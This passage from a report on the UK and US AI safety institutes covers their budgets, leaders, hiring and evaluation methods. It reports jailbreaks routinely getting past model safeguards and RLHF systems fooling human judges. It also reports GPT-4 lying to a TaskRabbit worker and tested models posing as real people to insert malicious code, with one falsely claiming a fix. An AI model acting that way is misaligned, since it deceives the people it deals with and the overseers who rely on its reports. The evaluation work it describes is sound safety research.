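Ministers then changed course and, on 24 October 2026, announced an additional £120 million for the institute. The Chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later, as Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirmed. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money was for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. It gave no period for this funding, though the Treasury specified three years for a smaller body in the same package, the AI Economics Institute. If the £120 million covers the three full financial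 years left in the settlement, the safety institute's annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million, well above its earlier peak. A longer period would mean a smaller annual increase.

The announcement came after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing, and two days after governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in the programming language PHP, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Budget also set aside £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, to investigate AI agents that go out of control, and £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab. These may make hiring harder for the institute, because both will want to recruit some of the same people.

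The New York Times had already reported in May that the institute's government backing was £360 million. The £240 million settlement and the new £120 million add up to the same amount, but the newspaper's figure must come from a different calculation because it was published five months before the second sum existed. The same article gave the American centre's funding for the year as about $10 million.

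If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their pay would come to £14.5 million, less than a quarter of the £60 million budget. The institute also has to pay its other employees and contractors, and it awards more than £15 million in research grants. Even so, it could probably afford to pay its best researchers more, but public-sector pay rules seem to limit what it can offer. From 2018 the Treasury had to approve most new salaries of £150,000 or more, which may be why the institute's pay scale stops just below that.

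### Where the four research leaders went

In May 2024 Hogarth named the institute's four research leaders: Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal as research directors, and Jade Leung as chief technology officer. Two years later Irving had become chief scientist and Summerfield was still a research director. That is good retention for an organisation that offered many of its staff two-year contracts, especially as Irving could have earned far more by returning to a company.

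The institute no longer listed Gal among its leaders in June 2026. He had kept his Oxford post throughout, so he could leave the government role without needing to find another job, and he may still advise the institute informally. The institute was looking for a research director in 2025 and again in October 2026, but it did not describe either search as an effort to replace Gal.

Leung rose the furthest, becoming chief technology officer within seven months of arriving from OpenAI. By May 2026 she was also AI adviser to the Prime Minister, then Keir Starmer, and she kept that role under Andy Burnham. As adviser she dealt with much more than safety. When the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, thanked her in September, he mentioned an AI agreement with Ukraine and the AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for new data centres.

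As the prime minister's adviser, Leung was about as close to the head of a government as a safety researcher could get, but her two jobs had competing aims. As chief technology officer she helped run the institute, which looks for dangers in AI companies' products, and as adviser she also worked on attracting the data centres those companies need. A prime minister might find it useful to have one person weigh both, and she could raise a worrying test result with him directly. But she might also have to weigh such a result against an investment she had helped to secure.

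Jade Leung gave up both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to Burnham's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford University. The government promised to appoint another adviser to the Prime Minister "in due course" and did not name a new chief technology officer.

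Leung can still advise the government in her new posts, but she no longer runs the institute's technical work day to day. This leaves Irving as the only safety recruit from the 2024 group with a full-time research post there, assuming he has not moved since June.

### The directors

The director manages the institute, while the chief scientist and research directors lead its science. The first director, Ollie Ilott, came from the Prime Minister's office. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, was interim director in the spring of 2026. By the end of November the institute had two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a letter to Burnham that the institute published.

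De Zoete had been Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street when the government set up the institute and held the Bletchley summit. Before that, he had been a special adviser to Michael Gove, the Conservative education secretary, and had co-founded Look After My Bills, a company that switches households to cheaper energy suppliers. He knows how ministers make decisions and had worked on the institute's creation, but he does not count as a safety recruit because his AI experience was in policy. Burnikell is much less of a public figure, and the institute did not list him among its leaders in June, so there is too little public information to classify him.

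Ilott, Beaumont and de Zoete had all worked in Downing Street or an intelligence agency. Safety researchers have been most prominent in the institute's scientific posts, while people who knew how government works have usually managed the organisation. This division may suit the researchers, since few of them joined to negotiate budgets with the Treasury, but it also gives a director from outside the field authority over staff and budgets.

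### Company ties and independence

Irving and Leung moved from AI companies to the institute, and AISI advertises the industry experience of its wider technical staff. Moves in the other direction are much harder to trace, because neither the 2024 progress report nor the institute's 2026 account of its staff gives the number of leavers or their new employers. The best-known move towards the companies was by Sunak, who had founded the institute as prime minister but never worked there. In October 2025 he became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, and promised to give his earnings to charity.

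Critics of such ties worry that testers will go easy on a company where they have friends or hope to work next. A tester who earns £145,000 and expects to leave within two years may be wary of offending a firm that could pay ten times as much. Even without acting corruptly, a tester might give a former colleague's explanation the benefit of the doubt or use milder wording in a report. The institute also relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily, which adds to the pressure not to offend them.

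The usual defence of hiring from AI companies is that nobody else can do the work. Companies do not tell the institute how they build and train their leading models, so people who have helped build one know things that outsiders would struggle to find out. If the institute excluded everyone who had worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, it would lose most of the people with that knowledge.

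The institute could draw on people without company ties for much of its testing, though probably not for its most senior alignment posts. Xander Davies, who leads its red team and was 25 in May 2026, joined after attending Harvard, choosing the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. His team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Other staff have come from GCHQ and universities.

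The institute's results give little sign of favouritism. The Indian Express reported that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, including Anthropic's and Google's. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot see whether it has softened anything before publication. A biased finding would matter more if the institute could block a model's release. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew louder.

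Several rules limit these conflicts. The institute's direct employees are civil servants, so the Civil Service Code requires them to act impartially and forbids them to use information from their work for private gain. When they leave, the Business Appointment Rules may require them to get approval for a new job, and the government can impose a waiting period or a lobbying ban. Critics have long complained that the appointment rules are hard to enforce.

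Shares may be the greater temptation, because a tester who owns them gains from a company's success without changing jobs. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a holding worth £10,000 at the first valuation would be worth over £2 million at the second. Hogarth gave up gains on that scale when he sold his stake. The department's published list of disposals covers only him, so the public cannot check what shares the researchers who came from AI companies still own.

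## How the US institute was staffed in 2024

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. In November, Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the US AI Safety Institute. The British taskforce had started as a new unit that reported directly to the prime minister, but the American institute was set up within NIST, an agency founded in 1901.

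NIST had about 3,400 employees and a similar number of guest researchers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024). Its scientists had worked on speech recognition since the 1990s and had spent years testing facial recognition for bias. Companies were used to cooperating with NIST because it is not a regulator, and the new institute would need their cooperation to test unreleased models. But NIST was short of money and would have to hire most of the people it wanted through the federal personnel system.

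### A $10 million budget

Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million to establish the institute in fiscal year 2024. Senators from both parties had asked for the money, which Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Funding* called a "down payment". Biden signed the spending package on 9 March 2024, four months after the institute was announced. The British taskforce's initial £100 million, about $125 million, was more than twelve times as large but had to last more than a year.

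NIST later advertised salaries of up to $191,900 for the institute's technical staff. At that top rate, $10 million would have covered 52 salaries for a year, with nothing left for computers, pensions or travel.

NIST could not easily make up the difference from its other funds. Its overall budget fell by more than 10% that year, according to *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted Congress to spend more. In *Examining NIST's Priorities for 2025 and Beyond* (2024), NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, asked a House committee for $50 million for the institute and NIST's other work under the executive order. She also testified that roof leaks had destroyed microscopes worth millions of dollars and that about 63% of NIST's research facilities fell below federal building standards. Two years later the institute's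 successor still had only about $10 million a year.

### Federal hiring rules and pay

In the executive order, Biden called for a "national surge in AI talent" in the federal government, FedScoop reported. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for federal agencies, responded around the end of December 2023 by giving every agency direct-hire authority for certain AI jobs. Under direct hire, an agency does not have to rank applicants or give preference to military veterans. The authority covered computer scientists, engineers and IT specialists working on AI, along with some analysts, and would last until 2028 unless the office ended it sooner.

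The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) also allowed temporary appointments of up to two years, according to Government Executive's *OPM authorizes hiring flexibilities for AI* (2024). Agencies could use them only for jobs that supported the AI effort, such as recruiting technical staff, and not for the technical jobs themselves.

NIST used direct hire for the institute. Its advertisement *IT Specialist (AI) Job in Anywhere in the U.S. (remote job)* (2024), open for one week in November, listed a salary of $103,490 to $191,900. The top figure was the legal pay ceiling for most federal employees that year and close to the British institute's usual maximum of £145,000. Both governments therefore paid senior testers about the same, and far less than the leading AI companies did.

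The two governments differed more in their conditions of employment than in pay. NIST would hire people to work from anywhere in the country, so a researcher in San Francisco could join the American institute without moving. The British institute wanted its senior researchers in London at least three days a week. But NIST accepted only US citizens, which ruled out the many foreign researchers at American AI companies and universities. Successful applicants also had to take a drug test and file a financial disclosure form every year. The form is confidential, so the public cannot use it to check what shares an employee owns.

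Some requirements fitted the job badly. NIST classified its AI testers as IT specialists, and all federal IT specialists must show competence in "Customer Service". A more useful rule required applicants to have a year of specialised experience, including technical evaluations of AI models for safety problems, and a degree could not substitute for it. In 2024 people could get that experience mainly at AI companies, a few university groups and specialist testing organisations, some of them in the AI safety community.

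### The leadership Raimondo chose

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named the institute's director and chief technology officer on 7 February 2024, and five more executives on 16 April. The table draws on two Department of Commerce press releases, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* and *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

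| Name | Announced | Role | Earlier career | Safety recruit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | February | Director | White House economic adviser with a law degree; helped to write the executive order | No |
| Elham Tabassi | February | Chief technology officer | NIST research scientist; led work on its AI Risk Management Framework | No |
| Paul Christiano | April | Head of AI safety | Ran an alignment team at OpenAI; founded the Alignment Research Center | Yes |
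| Adam Russell | April | Chief vision officer | Anthropologist; managed defence and intelligence research programmes; led an AI division at the University of Southern California | No |
| Mara Campbell | April | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Senior manager in the Commerce Department's Economic Development Administration | No |
| Rob Reich | April | Senior adviser | Stanford political scientist who wrote on ethics and technology; on leave from the university | No |
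| Mark Latonero | April | Head of international engagement | Deputy director of the White House's National AI Initiative Office; earlier an adviser at NIST | No |

Christiano is the only one of the seven who counts as a recruit from the AI safety community. Tabassi comes closest among the others, but her framework covers everyday problems such as unreliable or biased systems, and she had not specialised in severe harm from advanced models. Kelly and Latonero had worked on AI policy, which is not enough by itself to count them as recruits from that community.

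Three of the ten people the British government had named by February 2024 counted as safety researchers, but the ten included consultants and people on secondment, whereas all seven Americans held senior posts. Four of the seven came from elsewhere in the federal government, including Kelly, who ran the institute. As in London, the person in charge knew how government worked, and a safety researcher had a leading scientific job.

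Christiano held one of seven posts, but his role gave him more influence than that suggests. He was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that could threaten national security. Tabassi's duties also included evaluations, but she was responsible for the institute's technical programmes in general.

The institute depended heavily on Raimondo. She had announced it, picked its leaders and lent it a cabinet member's authority, which a small office inside a measurement agency would otherwise have lacked. If the Democrats lost the White House, she would leave, and so would Biden, who had signed the order behind much of the institute's work.

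### Technical staff below the leadership

The two press releases covered only the executives. The public evidence of technical hiring below them is mainly job advertisements, which describe the staff NIST wanted but don't show whom it hired.

The November advertisement was for people to test AI models, try to get past their safeguards and build the software for doing both. NIST's *Management and Program Analyst (AI) Job in Washington, DC* (2024), which opened two weeks earlier, was for an AI safety policy analyst to support the director, at up to $153,354. In January 2025 NIST was looking for a supervisor to manage evaluations, so the institute was still trying to fill some of its central posts more than a year after it was announced. Its British counterpart had over 30 technical researchers by May 2024.

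The advertisement for testers opened eight days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. He had promised to repeal Biden's executive order, which NIST cited by number in the job description. NIST also warned that new employees might have to serve a trial period. A researcher with a secure company job had good reason to hesitate, even if they didn't mind the lower pay.

Outside organisations could supply some of the missing expertise. The institute had a consortium of more than 200 universities, companies, unions and non-profits, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. But the consortium's members included AI developers such as Meta, so the institute still needed its own testers.

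### Paul Christiano's work before government

Christiano studied mathematics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and earned a PhD in computer science at Berkeley. He then joined OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team. He was also a research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford (Filan, 2021).

He is best known for helping to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a rule that awards points, and the AI system learns by trial and error to earn as many as possible. This works well for chess, where winning is easy to define, but it is much harder to write a rule for a helpful answer or a polite refusal.

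Christiano was the lead author of a 2017 paper that avoided this problem by having people compare examples. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second AI model, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give higher scores to the clips people prefer. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a person would choose the higher-scoring clip. A difference of one point means about 73%, and three points about 95%. The developers then train the original system to earn high scores from the reward model. In one experiment, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, although nobody had written down what a good backflip was.

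OpenAI later used the same method to make ChatGPT from a model that just continued text. The Department of Commerce described RLHF as a "foundational technical AI safety technique". That description is fair, but RLHF also made chatbots much easier to sell. Some safety researchers think it sped up the race between companies, though Christiano has defended the work.

The method can reward a system for fooling the people who judge it, which matters for testing. In another of the early experiments, a robot hand that was supposed to pick up an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that the people watching thought it had succeeded. A more capable system might fool its judges in ways that are much harder to notice.

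Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical research on aligning future AI systems with human interests. There he also launched ARC Evals, a project to test companies' models from outside. ARC Evals became a partner of the British taskforce in 2023 and then an independent organisation called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research).

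The project's best-known test was of GPT-4 before its release. With researchers' help, the model messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model falsely replied that it was a person with a vision impairment. The institute wanted to do similar work.

This experience came with ties to the companies. Christiano had worked for OpenAI and was one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and would eventually choose most of them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described the trustees as "financially disinterested", so the role should not have given him a stake in the company's profits. He stepped down in April 2024 to join the institute, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in *Maybe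 Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. He had also sat on the British taskforce's advisory board.

### His estimates of catastrophe

SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) called Christiano an "AI 'doomer'" in its headline. It quoted a podcast interview from the year before, in which he put the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at 50/50. He also gave a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover that left many or most humans dead.

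The two figures measure different things, but people confused them, so Christiano published a fuller list in April 2023, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* reproduced. He used "powerful AI" to mean AI capable enough to make human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Estimate | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | 22% | 15% from systems that humans build; 7% from smarter AI that those systems go on to build |
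| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of an AI takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% from a takeover; 9% from the other deaths above; 15% from other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia |

The "50/50" figure matches the last row, which includes futures in which most people survive. A reader who saw "50% chance of doom" in a news story would probably think everyone had an even chance of being killed. Christiano put the chance of most people dying at one in five. That is still a very high risk, so people at NIST could have found his views alarming without misreading him.

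He warned that the numbers were best guesses with no calculation behind them, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next. He told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure. Only the 15% for a takeover by systems that humans build had much to do with his research, and he did not recommend that anyone defer even to that. When a reader questioned the list, he added that this 15% would be more like 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. On that view, safety work greatly reduces the risk, which may help explain why he took a government job.

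His job at the institute did not depend on the rough numbers he had published. Testers can study whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon without first agreeing on the probability of extinction. Scientists at NIST, which runs some of the most precise clocks in the world, might still be uneasy about a colleague who published such rough numbers.

### The reported revolt at NIST

On 7 March 2024, before the government had announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST employees, including scientists, had threatened to resign over it. The story relied on at least two anonymous sources with "direct knowledge of the situation". It did not make clear whether the sources worked at NIST or how many employees had threatened to resign.

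The main objection was that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity, as some employees feared. Critics of effective altruism had long complained that its interest in human extinction drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and misinformation. NIST had worked on some of those harms for years, so an employee might reasonably worry about which risks would now get funding.

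The other complaint was about how Christiano was hired. One source claimed that officials had rushed him through the process and that nobody had known about it until that day. According to the story, Raimondo chose him directly, although the post was not political.

In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties had already criticised NIST on similar grounds, complaining that it had not announced a competitive process for research grants connected with the institute. They were concerned about a possible grant to RAND, which has links to effective altruism. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had been a trustee of the same Anthropic body as Christiano. This gave NIST's scientists a reason to care about the institute's selection process as well as the people it selected, though none of it shows that anyone acted improperly.

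Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended the appointment. He noted that Biden's order required work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and he considered Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. He wrote on X that quick hiring should be celebrated and that the order's tight deadlines made it necessary.

Kaushik was right about the deadlines. The direct-hire rules let agencies skip much of the usual competition, although it is unclear whether NIST used them to hire Christiano. Kaushik's claim about qualifications was somewhat too broad. Christiano, a computer scientist by training, knew how to find out what a model could do, but he would need biologists' help to judge whether its advice on a pathogen was accurate and dangerous.

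Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. He said NIST was used to methodical measurement and was now setting up a programme to evaluate "hypothetical risks from general purpose models". He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it drove away NIST's best scientists.

His point about hypothetical risks is a better criticism than the one about Christiano's link to a movement. A NIST scientist can check a facial recognition program's answers against the correct ones, but there are no past cases of loss of human control to check a test against. Testers have to look for abilities that might contribute to it, and they may disagree about which ones do. But anyone in the job would have faced the same difficulty, and Christiano had spent more time on it than almost anyone else Raimondo could have hired.

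Raimondo announced the appointment anyway, less than six weeks after the story. VentureBeat had asked her, Kelly and Christiano for comment and promised to update the article if they replied, but two years later it had added nothing. No NIST employee is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment. The sources may still have been right that people threatened to leave, since people often make such threats and then stay. But "revolt" is a strong word for a protest that could have involved two or three people at an agency of 3,400.

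## How the institutes obtained and tested AI models

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements to test companies' models, and neither has ever had a legal right to test them. A company can therefore decide whether government testers see its newest model and on what terms.

### Promises of early access

British ministers announced access to AI models before they had a team to use it. In June 2023, a month before the taskforce started hiring, Rishi Sunak said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had committed to "early or priority access" for safety research, according to Tech Monitor's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*. The companies could meet that commitment without letting testers look for problems before a model's release, because "priority access" could just mean generous use of a model already on sale.

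The companies made a better-known promise at the Bletchley Park summit that November. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among those that agreed with 11 countries to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to the AI Security Institute. The agreement was voluntary, and no company promised to hand over a particular model by a particular date.

The AI Security Institute records in its list of announcements that it had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. But Politico reported in April that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had not yet let the institute test a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. In May, Hogarth wrote that he had seen "real engagement" from the companies and would share more later, but he did not name a company or give a number of models. "Engagement" could mean anything from meetings to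 a finished test, so Hogarth and Politico may both have been right.

Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before releasing it in June 2024. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued that this access was probably as shallow as possible, since Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This was a guess, but the concern was reasonable, because a tester with little time and an ordinary version of a model may miss an ability that users discover months later.

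The US institute signed its first access agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic, which agreed to provide major new models before and after public release. The British and American institutes had agreed that April to test models jointly and share access to them, and they did so in the autumn.

### The steps of an evaluation

The first joint test the two institutes published was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The table shows who controls each step of such a test.

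| Step | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Agreement | Both sides, but the company can refuse |
| Version of the model, its safeguards and the length of access | The company |
| Choice of risk areas | The institute, within the limits of its access |
| Question sets, agent tasks and expert probing | The institute |
| Comparison with people | The institute, often using data from the researchers who built the benchmark |
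| Report to the company | The institute writes it; the company decides what to do about it |
| Publication | The institute for its own results; the company for its own safety documents |
| Release of the model | The company |

Anthropic gave both institutes a pre-release version of a model for a limited period. With the most basic access, testers can only send a model prompts and read the answers, much as a customer would. Deeper access may include a version without safeguards, or the model's full "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. Companies differ in what they allow. When the British institute tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research, it could read the full reasoning of the three Anthropic models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

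The institutes tested Sonnet's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They ran separate tests but discussed methods and results. Before the main tests, staff ran trial versions on a smaller "development set" of tasks and read through the results for faults. According to their technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), they then adjusted the prompts and software before running the full set. Without these trials, a model might fail because of a badly worded instruction, and the testers would underestimate how dangerous it was.

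The American institute used part of LAB-Bench, a collection of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical biology research. The questions require skills such as interpreting a DNA sequence or a table in a research paper. Most biology benchmarks ask for textbook knowledge, on which models already did about as well as experts, so the testers would have learned little from a higher score on those. But LAB-Bench is public, so a company may have trained its model on the answers.

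In agent tasks, the model has to do something rather than answer a question. The testers' software sends it a description of the task and the available tools, and the model replies with a proposed action, such as a command to run. The software carries out the action on an isolated computer, adds the result to the record of the exchange and sends the whole record back to the model. This continues until the model finishes or runs out of steps. In the American hacking tests of OpenAI's o1, the limit was 100 messages.

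US AISI and UK AISI (2024) reported in their o1 study that the American testers gave each model ten attempts at each hacking task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule raises scores a lot, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. o1 solved 45% of the tasks under this rule and averaged 35% on single attempts. The rule makes sense for hacking because an intruder who can keep trying needs only one success.

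In expert probing, specialists watch the model or read its transcripts to judge whether a task resembled real work and why the model failed, which a score cannot show. In the o1 test, people from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reviewed the hacking transcripts and judged how realistic the tasks were. The National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. As a government body, the American institute could call on these agencies, which partly made up for its small staff.

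PhD-level experts had answered the LAB-Bench questions, so the institute could compare Sonnet's answers with theirs. For hacking, it used the time the first human team took to solve each challenge in a competition, which ranged from under ten minutes to many hours. Neither comparison is exact. The testers also spent far less on running the models than it would have cost to pay a person for the same work, so a user with a bigger budget might have got better results.

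Both institutes gave Anthropic their initial findings before the model's release and published them on 19 November, four weeks after it. They published their findings on o1 13 days after its release. The British institute did not publish its biology findings for either model. Withholding them may have been sensible, since details of a model's skill with pathogens could help someone misuse it, but it meant that outsiders could not check the work.

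Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentioned the joint testing as part of the company's work with outside experts. OpenAI's safety document for o1 said that the institutes had tested a version of the model, but that their evaluations were "not included in this report". Readers had to get the results from the governments. Both institutes warned that their results did not indicate whether a model was safe to release, so neither company could honestly present the tests as official approval.

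### What the 2024 tests found

The headline scores come from two NIST reports, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The first compares the upgraded Sonnet with its earlier version and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The second compares o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
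|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" hacking tasks | 36% | 29% | 36% or 46% | 46% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

On the American test of improving a machine-learning model, 0% meant no improvement and 100% meant the largest improvement people had achieved. The British hacking tasks came from a set of 47, 32 of which the institute had developed privately.

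Neither Sonnet nor o1 was a large advance on the comparison models. On the 40 American hacking challenges, Sonnet solved 13, the best comparison model 14, and o1 18. The institutes' formula gives a standard error of about eight percentage points for o1's score of 45%, so its ten-point lead could be partly luck. The lead is more convincing because o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model had solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them had.

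NIST's summary gave o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 36%, but the technical report gave it as 46%. Either way, o1 did not beat the best of the older models. Its score may have been lowered by problems in the version OpenAI supplied, which had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors, and warned that a better-optimised version might score higher.

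A more serious problem is that the two sets of results are inconsistent. The upgraded Sonnet scored 57% on improving machine-learning models in November, but no more than 49% in December, when it was a comparison model for o1. On the UK institute's general reasoning tasks, none of the four models scored above 47% in November, but one of them scored 58% in December. The models had not changed, so the institutes had presumably altered the tasks, the agent software or the scoring. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models within one exercise, but not for tracking progress between exercises.

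In biology, Sonnet without tools did significantly worse than human experts in every category except questions about tables. With software for analysing DNA and protein sequences, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about those sequences. A test without the software would not have shown this, even though a scientist using the model could easily add it.

The American institute used publicly available jailbreaks and got past Sonnet's safeguards in most cases. The British institute used public jailbreaks as well as its own, and found that people could routinely get past the safeguards. Other companies' models had the same weakness at the time. The o1 exercise did not include a safeguards test, and the institutes' version lacked some of the protections OpenAI planned for the public release.

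### The American agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the American body, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. All these agreements were voluntary, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

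The companies would often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what information a model could provide even if the public version would refuse to answer. The agreements also allowed testing in classified settings and after a model's release. The centre could draw on a taskforce of specialists from across the government, including from ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories. Microsoft signed a similar agreement with the British institute.

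CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased models. It published far fewer, including tests of Chinese models. The new agreements gave the government more information about the industry, but gave the public little opportunity to judge how good the testing was.

### British test results in 2026

The hacking tasks from 2024 soon became too easy to distinguish between the best models. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. It also estimated that the length of some hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

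The institute responded with harder tests. According to its text in OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it had started by questioning models in a chat window, then moved on to separate hacking challenges and finally to simulations of a whole attack. Each separate challenge tests one skill, but a real attacker has to get into one computer, find a way from there to the next, and keep track of the attack over many hours.

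One simulation, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first looking over a company's network to taking complete control of it. AISI estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten. The model also completed 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

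In May the institute tested a newer version of the same model, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. The success rate had doubled within a month, but ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better almost one time in five, given nine successes in all. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial control system, gave stronger evidence of progress. The newer Mythos completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had completed it before.

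These networks were easier targets than those of a well-run company, where a security team might notice an intruder long before step 32. The results are a better guide to what the model could do to a small business or a neglected public network, which may have nobody monitoring it. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reported that the institute was building harder tests with active defences.

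In August the institute reported on tests in which models with live internet access acted without permission. Some of them, including Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, posed as real people to try to insert malicious code into real software, according to GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance*. When testers asked one model for an explanation, it said it had made a mistake and falsely claimed to have fixed it.

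Live internet access makes a test more realistic, since a model may behave differently in an obviously artificial setting. But it can also put members of the public at risk during a government safety test, so the institute needs good containment, as the companies do.

### The interruption of September 2026

IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reported that in August 2026 Narayan, the AI minister, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, a claim that looked much less certain within weeks.

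In early September the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The government replied that the institute was still working with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. In a letter quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute added that Anthropic had given nobody outside the United States access to the model, Mythos 5.1. If so, Anthropic had not singled out the British testers, but they still could not test one of the year's most important models.

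On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House wanted to check the security of American models before companies shared them with foreign partners. The US government had already restricted foreign access earlier in the year, when it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

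The White House then dropped the request, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October relayed by The Straits Times in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer or shorter.

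Narayan announced on 12 October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others. The White House's reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so the announcement alone did not show that the institute had regained full access. Ministers have never confirmed that it lost access more widely. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, reports that Narayan was confident about the new arrangement but said that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

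### The promised British legislation

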